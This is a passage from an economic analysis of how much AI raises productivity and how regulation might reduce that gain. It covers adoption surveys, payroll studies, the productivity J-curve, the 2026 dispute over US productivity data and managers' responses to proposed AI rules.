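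Experimenters need tasks that take an hour or two, have a clear end and produce something graders can score, and AI tends to be good at such tasks. The web server was a new, self-contained program, whereas Becker and colleagues' developers had to fit their changes into large projects with many unwritten conventions. A forecaster who applies the 55.8% to all programming assumes that most programming resembles the web server task.

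Even on suitable tasks, AI saves time only in the hours when people use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average. If it cut the time their tasks took by 40%, as it did in the writing experiment, those 1.5 hours replaced 2.5 hours of unaided work, a gain of one hour, or 2.5% of a forty-hour week.

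Checking the AI's work uses up some of that hour. Becker and colleagues found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them. Experiments can miss this time because the graders do the checking and nobody counts their hours. In a law firm or a hospital, a senior colleague does the checking and usually earns more than the person whose time AI saved.

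Other steps in the process may also take as long as before. Suppose a software release needs two weeks of coding and six weeks of testing, legal review and customer approval. Halving the coding time shortens the release by one week, or 12.5%, and the firm gains no more than that until it reorganises the other six weeks. The same kind of bottleneck slows economic growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

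The value of saved time also depends on how people use it. They may write longer reports that colleagues then have to read. Some of METR's developers said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, so the hours saved may not match the gain in value. One firm's gain can also be another firm's loss. Census Bureau researchers report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that sales and marketing is the most common use of AI, at 52% of the firms that have adopted it. Some of the gain from better advertising comes from winning competitors' customers, and that part adds nothing to G.

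These effects mostly push the firm's gain below the experimental figure, but there are exceptions. AI can make it worth doing work that nobody would have paid for before, and an experiment that compares completion times on a fixed task doesn't measure that gain.

### How quickly the figures age

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how fast AI's abilities are changing. It measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as that of the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

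A success rate isn't a productivity gain, but it does set a limit on what a buyer can save. Suppose a client lets an AI agent try a project first, checks the result, and hires a person if it fails. The client saves money if

success rate × price of the human's work > cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking

In October 2025, an AI attempt at a $200 project was worthwhile only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $5. Thirteen months later, the limit was almost $83, enough for a client to pay someone to check the work for an hour or more. Clients still have to check because well over half of the attempts fail.

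The index covers self-contained digital projects with written briefs, and most jobs are different. Still, the experiments behind the forecasts are far older than these results. The 27% saving in Acemoglu's calculation comes from two studies, one of customer support with data from 2020 and 2021, and one of writing with data from early 2023. A regulator who began an impact assessment in October 2025 with the best evidence then available would have had to redo this part before finishing.

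### How many firms and workers use AI

The main official US data on AI adoption come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 firms every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, rising to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to have grown almost sevenfold in three years, but multiplying the growth within each wording, which excludes the jump when the question changed, gives a little under fourfold.

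Short-term trends in the series can also mislead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, in which AI use at large companies seemed to be falling. By October 2026, under the broader wording, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI. Willison also noticed that the Bureau reworded the question again on 19 October 2026, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, because of a presidential order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms couldn't answer after the change, though nobody has established that the new name is the reason.

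In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share was 7.7% in 2021 and that national rates in 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Finland's rate was 37.8% in 2025. It reached 55% in 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

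Other sources give much higher rates. More than half the customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, paid for AI in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which warns that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. McKinsey finds that nearly nine in ten of its survey respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the McKinsey and Ramp figures with the Census Bureau's and points out that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

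*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, makes the most careful comparison, using the Census survey, a survey of individuals and a survey of executives, all from the end of 2025. The rates below come from that note and the other sources above.

| Source | Who | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' survey, via Allen | US workers, November 2025 | Generative AI at work, every day | 12% |
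| Census Bureau, via Allen | US firms, December 2025 | Any business function, past two weeks | 18% |
| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more staff, 2025 | Any AI technology | 20% |
| Census Bureau, via *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms weighted by employees, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 32% |
| Individuals' survey, via Allen | US workers, November 2025 | Generative AI at work, at all | 41% |
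| Ramp, via Benaich | Ramp's US customers, September 2026 | Paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| Executives' survey, via Allen | US workers, November 2025 | Employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, via Benaich | Managers in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

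Estimates of AI adoption in the United States in late 2025 range from 12% to 78%, and all of them may be right. They differ partly because some count firms and others count workers. Suppose that 99 firms have five employees each and one has 500. If only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but about half of all workers have an employer that does. Real American firms vary more in size, but 57% have fewer than five employees, and the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce.

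Allen thinks such differences in sampling and units are probably the largest cause of the spread. They seem to explain less than one might expect, because weighting by employees lifts the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, about a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how people interpret the question and who answers it. Allen suggests that firms may read the Census question as being about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI. The person who fills in the form may also not know whether colleagues use AI. In the Census data, workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms report using it in a business function.

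How often people use AI matters more than any of this for estimating gains. Among American workers, 41% had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In the survey of executives, 35% used AI for no more than an hour a week. A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee in marketing uses a chatbot or the whole company runs on AI agents. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by separately treating whether a firm uses AI, what share of its staff use it and how often they do so.

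### Output, jobs and pay

Most firms report that AI has had no effect on their productivity or employment so far. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, while American employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Tabarrok reports similar employment results from a much larger Census Bureau survey. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI hadn't changed their total employment, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

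Payroll records don't depend on anyone's impressions. In the best-known study of this kind, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of their pay and hours. They found essentially no effect on either, although AI chatbots had become common in those jobs. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, close to the 2.5% that executives' 1.5 hours a week would imply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one clear exception in American payroll records, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by roughly 16% relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while older workers were unaffected.

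G can be above zero even when payroll is flat. If a worker produces 3% more for the same salary, the gain goes to the employer or its customers. National productivity figures should eventually reflect this gain, but they have problems of their own. The Danish data also stop in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

Studies that compare firms find a stronger link between AI use and performance. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that AI adoption and labour productivity rise together across Europe, especially for image recognition and process automation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that American firms which use AI more broadly perform better commercially. Neither result establishes that AI is the cause. Yotzov and colleagues find that productive firms are more likely to use AI, and well-run firms would probably adopt any new technology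 early.

AI developers have the most detailed records of AI use. In Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of conversations with Claude. The report classed 57% of use as helping people with a task and 43% as doing the task for them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work. Usage logs show what people attempt, but rarely whether the result was good or how long the work would have taken without AI. Each company's logs also cover only its own customers. The logs can still help cost-benefit analysts account for neglected benefits that barely register in GDP, such as a parent getting a school form explained for free.

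### The same figure in opposite arguments

Supporters and opponents of regulation often cite the same adoption rates. Only 8.4% of Polish firms used AI in 2025. A supporter can argue that a rule there would sacrifice little economic gain because so few firms use AI, while an opponent can argue that Polish firms are already behind and need relief from rules. Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce that published Colajanni's paper, leans toward the opponents' view. In the foreword, its president calls for policies that enable businesses to invest, especially the small firms that lag behind.

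High adoption rates can also be used to argue for or against regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of small and medium-sized EU firms in a Eurobarometer survey use AI or algorithmic management (software that helps managers run their staff). A business group could cite this as evidence of how much a strict rule would put at risk. A trade union could reply that 36% of those users, or about 15% of all firms surveyed, monitor performance with the software, and that their employees need protection. Most users also described their use as limited and experimental, which weakens both claims.

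The identity from the start of the analysis explains why the number can't settle the matter. Suppose that harm and gain both grow in proportion to use. Let u be the adoption rate, h the harm and g the gain for each percentage point of adoption, with r, s and C as before. Then

net benefit = u × (r × h − s × g) − C

The adoption rate multiplies the bracket but can't change its sign, so greater use adds to the gains from a good rule or the losses from a bad one. The table below shows two invented rules, each with a fixed compliance cost of $500 million, at three adoption rates: the share of US firms that use AI, the share of workers who use it, and the share of workers whose employer uses it.

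| Adoption rate used | Rule prevents $30 million of harm and forgoes $20 million of gain per point | Rule prevents $20 million of harm and forgoes $30 million of gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | −$320 million | −$680 million |
| 41% | −$90 million | −$910 million |
| 78% | +$280 million | −$1,280 million |

The left-hand rule passes only at the highest adoption rate, because it needs enough users to cover its fixed cost. The right-hand rule fails at every rate, and by more as use grows. An analyst can easily get the left-hand column wrong by mixing units. If the $30 million and the $20 million came from a study of people who use AI, the analyst has to multiply them by 41. Multiplying by 78 counts millions of workers who don't use AI and turns a loss into a gain.

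Today's adoption rate is the wrong one to use for a rule that will apply for years. Firms are fairly good at predicting their own AI use six months ahead, but that doesn't show they can predict it ten years ahead. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Finland's adoption rate rose 17 points in a single year, which is more than Poland's entire rate of 8.4%, so an assessment that treated Poland's rate as permanent would understate both the harm prevented and the gain forgone. These surveys can't show how far existing rules are the reason for low adoption.

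Some campaigners treat adoption data as proof of AI's effects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) says that AI use "is leading to small business job growth". The Census answers give little support to that as a general claim, since almost as many firms reported job cuts as job gains and the pattern was similar across firm sizes. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts that nobody knows how large the effects will be, and concludes that governments should enforce existing law and hold off on new mandates. Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, start from much the same uncertainty but recommend rules that adapt to risk, with controlled trials and staged deployment. The disagreement is about how hard it would be to undo a bad rule or a bad deployment, which adoption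 surveys don't measure.

The assumption that harm grows with use also fails for some of the most important rules. If a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger depends on what the model can do and who gets hold of it, and hardly at all on how many businesses use chatbots. For a rule on such models, a higher adoption rate raises G but barely changes H. For a rule on hiring software, harm does grow with use, but the useful number is how many applicants employers screen with AI, which a count of firms doesn't measure.

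## Productivity statistics and the J-curve argument

If AI were already making workers much more productive, national statistics should show output growing faster than hours worked. In the United States, output per hour grew slowly throughout the 2010s while investment in AI multiplied. Something similar had happened with computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

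Many economists explain this with the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it. The cause is intangible investment, which is spending that official statistics largely miss, such as on redesigned work processes, training and in-house data. If the explanation is right, weak productivity figures don't prove that G is small.

### Where the dip comes from

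When a firm pays people to reorganise its work around AI, statisticians count the wages as an expense but don't count the new way of working as output, though they would count a new office building. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this gap distorts measured growth when new technologies arrive. Their standard precedent is electricity, because factory owners took a generation to work out layouts that made good use of it.

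A hypothetical firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's processes around AI, which creates an asset worth $1 million. After that, all 100 make goods again, and the redesign adds $150,000 of output a year.

| Period | Output that statisticians count | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
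| Redesign year | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | $10.15 million | 101.5 | 100 |

The firm looks 10% less productive in the redesign year because the asset it is building isn't counted as output, and 1.5% more productive afterwards because the asset isn't counted as an input. True productivity never changes in this example, since the extra $150,000 is the return on a $1 million investment. An analyst who took that $150,000 as AI's gain and left out the $1 million would overstate G.

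For a whole economy, the model gives the error in measured growth as

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = h × (g_K − g_I)

The error in measured productivity growth is h × (g_K − g_I), where h is hidden investment as a share of output, g_K is the growth rate of the stock of hidden capital and g_I is the growth rate of investment in it. Suppose hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 40% a year while the stock grows by 15%. The error is 0.02 × (0.15 − 0.40), or −0.5 percentage points, so true growth of 1.2% is measured as 0.7%. Some years later, hidden investment is 5% of output and grows by only 2% a year, while the stock grows by 12%. The error is now +0.5 points, so the same true growth is measured as 1.7%. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error is zero.

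### How much investment goes uncounted

Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its recorded assets, the excess may reflect trained staff and good processes. Across listed US companies, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with two to three dollars of market value. They had no comparable company data for software and computers, so they assumed ten dollars of market value for each dollar of those assets, based on an earlier study that estimated about twelve, with a standard error of four.

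On that assumption, correcting for software alone puts US TFP 18.2% above the official level at the start of 2017. Software investment had been growing faster than other investment since the 1990s, so software was still in the dip of the J-curve. Correcting for computer hardware added 4.4%, but hardware spending had slowed enough that official figures now overstated annual growth by about 0.2 points. Correcting for research and development made almost no difference because firms had been investing in it steadily for decades. The 2018 draft put the combined adjustment at 22% by the end of 2017. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), puts it at 15.9% for hardware and software.

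These estimates depend on share prices, so if investors overprice technology companies, the method counts the excess as hidden capital. The draft's multipliers for research and development vary substantially from year to year, in line with overall market valuations, which is a reason to be wary of applying the method to AI companies today.

The draft also tests whether hidden investment explains the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004, and finds that it doesn't. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. With the adjustment, it fell from 2.53% to 0.85%, a larger drop. Hidden investment was considerable in both periods, so correcting for it raised growth in both. It hides a slowdown or a boom only if it is larger in one period than in the other. People who cite the J-curve to explain away slow growth often miss that the adjustment left the slowdown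 in place.

The draft has only a rough calculation for AI itself. US growth in 2010–2017 was 0.55 percentage points a year below its rate before the financial crisis, a shortfall that came to $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded AI investment in 2016 was $26 billion to $39 billion. Hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount to account for the shortfall. The economists thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller.

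### What happened to manufacturers that adopted AI

The J-curve model treats the dip as an error in the accounts, but data from American factories suggest that part of it is a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines plants' production records with a survey of manufacturers about 2017 and 2021, conducted with the Census Bureau. AI here means systems such as machine vision for spotting defects, not chatbots. Only 22.8% of plants reported any use in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

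A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controls for size, other technology and many other characteristics. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and a digitally advanced factory would probably lose much less.

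Factories that adopted AI showed physical signs of disruption, holding more half-finished goods, buying more robots and shedding workers. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was linked to dropping management routines that had worked well before. Correcting for uncounted investment would not turn these losses into gains, so they belong in G as a cost.

The survivors then grew faster. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Firms of all ages that used more AI increased employment by 0.8% over four years, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Both results leave out plants that closed, so they overstate the upswing for the whole group that started. McElheran and colleagues didn't know the year in which each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022,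 so they could not determine when gains overtake losses. Their evidence is stronger for the downward part of the curve than for the upward part.

### The dispute over US data in 2026

US productivity has grown faster since about 2022, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's productivity gains had begun to show. Official statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, even though the economy had grown at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose 2.7% in 2025, and wrote that the country was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

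Chad Syverson, who co-developed the J-curve model, is more cautious about crediting AI with the recent acceleration in productivity. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, he points out that the faster growth began in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that new business formation and job-switching had picked up at about the same time. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also lists business formation as a possible cause, along with telework, and considered AI use at work probably too limited at that point to explain the acceleration. Syverson thinks AI could be contributing by now even if something else started the acceleration.

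Syverson also checked whether productivity growth has sped up most in the industries that use AI most. It has, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The relationship becomes more than twice as strong without retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI. But he warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky when there are so few to compare.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the acceleration is mostly a leftover of the pandemic. He says firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return sooner than it did, and have since let the surplus go, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Output has grown at about its pre-pandemic pace since then, while growth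 in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 points a year. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from a norm of 3% to about 5% a year.

The industry data fit this account. Luck compared six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries cut hours after 2022. The extent to which an industry had kept surplus workers did predict these cuts, even with AI exposure in the same regression. However, the detailed productivity data end in 2024, when fewer than one US firm in ten told the Census Bureau it used AI to produce goods or services. The comparison can be evidence against a large early effect, but not against one that began in 2025.

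The three economists also measure the acceleration differently.

| Reading | Recent growth in output per hour | Comparison period | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | 2.2% a year since mid-2022 | 1.5% in the 2010s | 0.7 points |
| Luck | 2.4% a year since 2022 | 1.3% in 2013–2019 | 1.1 points |
| Brynjolfsson, via Ma | 2.7% in 2025 | 1.4% over the past decade | 1.3 points |

Productivity growth was roughly 2.5% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, the most recent that Luck covers. That is faster than in the 2010s, but it lies between Syverson's trend and Brynjolfsson's estimate, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

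Labour productivity can also rise for reasons other than better technology. RAND, a research organisation, splits labour productivity growth into better-qualified workers, more capital per worker and TFP. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. Luck notes that this series grew by just 0.07% over the same four quarters. A single year of the series is noisy, but the gap with labour productivity growth is large.

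That 0.07% is hard to reconcile with a harvest phase, in which measured TFP growth should exceed true growth. It is compatible with a deep dip, because the San Francisco series, like the official one, leaves out intangible investment. Luck allows for this possibility when he writes that the slowdown in capital is difficult to reconcile with a technology boom "unless intangible capital is being dramatically mismeasured". Brynjolfsson and Luck therefore disagree mainly about intangible investment, which neither series measures.

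Brynjolfsson's claim also fits poorly with his own model, in which the measurement error changes sign only when hidden investment starts to grow more slowly than the stock it has built up. Syverson observes that spending on AI infrastructure grew very quickly and was clearly visible in the national accounts by 2025, and business adoption sped up too. If hidden investment grew along with them, the statistics were still understating growth in 2025. Brynjolfsson may instead mean that firms are now benefiting from investments they made in software and data in the 2010s, but that would add little to G for AI.

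Some evidence supports an AI effect on productivity. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, notes that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He thinks earlier job cuts there corrected pandemic overhiring, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the cuts continue during a boom. However, growth in one industry is not enough to establish that AI is raising national productivity, especially when that industry sells the equipment and software other industries are buying.

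### The Congressional Budget Office's adjustment

With this dispute unresolved, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added 0.1 percentage points a year to its forecast of TFP growth in February 2026, the first allowance for AI in its baseline. It projects that output in 2036 will be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, as Fortune (2026) reports. At the conversion used for the task-based forecasts, that is a G of about $1.3 trillion over the decade.

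The CBO attributes the gain to wider use of generative AI applications "currently in production", according to Quartz. The estimate therefore seems to include little or no gain from better systems, though AI agents improved a great deal during 2026 alone. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told reporters he would now assume a larger boost but doubted anybody can know its size, according to Columbia Gorge News.

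The AI adjustment is small relative to the uncertainty in the CBO's growth forecast. The CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that average annual economic growth to 2036, before correcting for inflation, will fall between 2.7% and 5.1%. That range is 24 times as wide as the AI adjustment, so it would be hard to judge whether the adjustment was right from the accuracy of the ten-year forecast.

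Luck worries about what will happen to the federal budget if the productivity gains turn out to be temporary. A lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years, and he estimates that a full reversal of the recent acceleration would add about $2.2 trillion to borrowing. That would take a forecasting error of about 0.7 points a year, seven times the AI adjustment of 0.1 points. The CBO projects economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 and population growth of 0.3%, which leaves about 1.5% per person. It doesn't appear to have assumed that the recent pace of productivity growth will continue, so $300 billion is a better measure of how much of the deficit depends on its assumption about AI. The Trump administration expects economic growth of 3.0% a year, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

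An agency estimating the economic gain an AI rule would forgo could reasonably use the CBO's figure as its central case, because it is official and nobody produced it to influence the rule. But the agency should not treat the figure as a cautious lower bound, because Acemoglu's 1.1% GDP gain is almost the same size, and a real dip like the one in manufacturing could make the early years worse than either forecast.

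### Telling a delayed gain from a missing one

Advocates of large forecasts can use the J-curve to answer almost any disappointing figure. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for ranking companies by how much they could gain from AI, calls the J-curve the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns are. The paper puts the wait for returns at 24 to 42 months for a firm's investment, and at 20 to 30 years for major technologies across an economy. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI has no effect, since earlier J-curves ran well beyond a decade. An analyst who accepts these claims can keep expecting a large gain until the 2040s, whatever the statistics show.

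The J-curve argument justifies losing confidence in a large gain from AI only slowly when productivity statistics are weak, but it does not make weak statistics evidence for a large gain. Suppose an analyst thinks a large gain and a small one are equally likely. A large gain has a 70% chance of producing weak statistics in the first few years because of the initial dip, and a small gain has a 90% chance. Weak statistics then lower the probability of a large gain from 50% to 44%. If the next few years are also weak, and the chance of that was 40% with a large gain and still 90% with a small one, the probability falls to 26%. While the statistics are weak, confidence in a large gain has to come from other evidence, such as experiments or the pace of improvement in AI models. An analyst who stays at 50% however long the statistics remain weak is assuming that weak statistics are equally likely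 with either gain.

The model limits how much growth can stay hidden. To conceal 0.7 points of growth a year when hidden investment is growing 10 points faster than the stock, firms would have to be spending 7% of output on it. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is about $2.1 trillion a year in staff time, training and reorganisation. Much of this would show up in payrolls, consultants' fees and surveys of how people spend their working hours. Statisticians could also ask firms about it directly, and if firms reported only a tenth of that sum, the dip could not be hiding 0.7 points of growth a year.

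Under the J-curve argument, the dip must also end. If spending on AI levels off, the hidden stock will come to grow faster than investment, and measured productivity growth should rise above the true rate. If the technology never raises output, there would be no such rise, and the investment boom would end in written-off projects. A long spending boom delays this test, so an analyst can learn little from the wait alone.

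Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times would be a quicker test. If the J-curve argument is right, firms that started in 2023 should be pulling ahead of similar firms that are still reorganising, and their lead should grow with time since adoption. A study would need each firm's starting date and would have to count the firms that failed or gave up on AI, information the manufacturing data could not fully provide. It would also have to allow for the fact that well-run firms tend to adopt early.

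Later data could also count against Luck's explanation, because firms can shed a surplus of workers only once. If output per hour keeps growing by more than 2% a year through 2027 and 2028 while hours stop falling, the pandemic surplus will be a poor explanation, and AI a more likely one. If productivity growth drops back towards 1.5% as firms resume hiring, he was probably right about 2022 to 2026, though AI could still matter later.

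Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology that creates no significant intangible value would not count as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Economists could test for intangible value from AI now by checking whether each dollar companies spend on it raises their market value by more than a dollar. But a bubble would produce the same result, so the test would measure investors' expectations rather than what firms have achieved.

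### The cost of a rule during the dip

If the J-curve describes AI correctly, a rule that takes effect now would apply while firms are investing heavily but have gained little extra output so far. Such a rule could cost either less or more than one adopted later.

The argument that the J-curve lowers the cost of safety rules rests on timing. Suppose AI will eventually yield $100 billion a year. If those gains had already begun, a rule that delayed all of them by a year would cost about $97 billion at a 3% discount rate. If they won't begin for ten years, the same delay costs about $72 billion at 3% and $48 billion at 7%. Delay also postpones the spending and disruption of the initial dip, which reduces the cost further. For the plants in which adoption reduced productivity by 44%, a rule that made managers wait until they had the right staff might have saved money.

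The argument for a higher cost is that if a rule lowers the return firms expect, they may invest less today, and everyone loses the output that investment would have produced in later years. Suppose a new rule persuades the owner of the invented firm to drop the redesign. The firm saves $1 million and gives up $150,000 a year. If the redesign would never have worn out, the lost output is worth $2.1 million at a 7% discount rate and $5 million at 3%, so the rule's net cost on this one project is $1.1 million or $4 million. Compliance may also occupy the engineers, lawyers and managers who would have done the reorganising, making the productivity dip longer and deeper.

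Productivity statistics would at first show that loss as a gain. When the owner drops the redesign, the ten workers go back to making goods, and measured output returns to $10 million instead of falling to $9 million. An official who evaluated the rule after a year would find productivity 11% higher in the regulated firm than in one that went ahead with the redesign. The loss would appear only later, when the regulated firm missed the growth that the redesign would have brought. Early productivity data are therefore a poor guide to s, the share of the gain that a rule destroys, and make the rule look less harmful than it is.

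A rule's cost also depends on whether firms know about it before they reorganise. Suppose a documentation requirement adds $100,000 to the $1 million redesign if the firm plans for it from the start, but forces the firm to redo $300,000 of work if it comes afterwards. The early rule is cheaper in that case, provided it doesn't change. If a government issues a rule in 2027 and rewrites it in 2029, firms may have to pay to comply with both versions. A later section discusses whether officials should wait for better evidence.

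The kind of rule matters at least as much as its timing. Most hidden investment happens in the firms that use AI, as they retrain staff and reorganize work. A rule on hiring or lending software directly affects that investment. A rule that requires a few frontier developers to test their models and report incidents has little effect on it, unless testing delays models that other firms are planning around. The J-curve therefore supports caution about rules on users of AI more strongly than it supports leaving developers unregulated.

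## How much regulation slows AI use

To measure s, the share of AI's gain lost because of a rule, an economist would have to compare AI use under the rule with what it would have been without the rule, and then value the difference. Researchers have so far done only parts of this. Some have asked managers what they would do under AI rules, and others have recorded what firms did under a different law.

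### What managers say they would do

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised survey in August 2019, reported by Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* They surveyed 1,245 managers at US firms with at least 50 employees in health care, transport and retail. A control group read a short text about the practical challenges of AI. Each of the other managers read about one of four kinds of law: the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general AI law; the plans of their own industry's regulator; existing law on negligence and discrimination; or California's new privacy law. All the managers then said in how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would use AI in the following year.

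The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the proposed general AI law lowered it by 0.55, or about 16%, and reading about existing law lowered it at least as much. Reading about the industry regulator had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

The 16% drop is hard to use as an estimate of s because existing law already applied to these firms. The reminder didn't change what they had to do, yet managers cut their plans. The drop was also concentrated in firms with revenue under $10 million. The Algorithmic Accountability Act was aimed at firms with receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so most of the managers who reacted would have been exempt. They seem to have responded more to the prospect of legal trouble than to any particular duty.

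The managers did not plan to spend less on AI overall. Those who read about the general law moved about 3% of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and software from outside vendors. Training is part of the hidden investment in the J-curve, so this shift could still slow later gains. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), gives more prominence to another result, that the texts made managers take problems such as accidents and privacy more seriously. If that changes how they use AI, the effect belongs on the benefit side, in r.

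Even if the number of processes really fell by 16%, the loss of value would probably be smaller, because managers would drop the least useful ones. Suppose the value of each process declines steadily from the most valuable to the least, which is worth nothing. Dropping the bottom 16% then loses only 2.6% of the total value. The loss approaches 16% only if managers can't tell in advance which processes will be valuable.

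### Early evidence from the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties apply in stages. So far, researchers have found little change in what firms do. In *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), a small interview study, ten of eleven participants said the Act had not yet noticeably affected how their companies used AI. They either didn't know the law well or had done nothing specific to comply with it, so their answers are a poor guide to how compliance will affect AI use.

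Business groups report much larger effects. The trade association ACT | The App Association commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms and found that 58% of AI developers in the EU and Britain blamed regulation for delayed launches, compared with 44% in the United States. Six in ten European and British firms also reported late access to frontier models. Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a general AI law, so many of these delays must come from other rules. The association lists privacy and competition laws among the causes.

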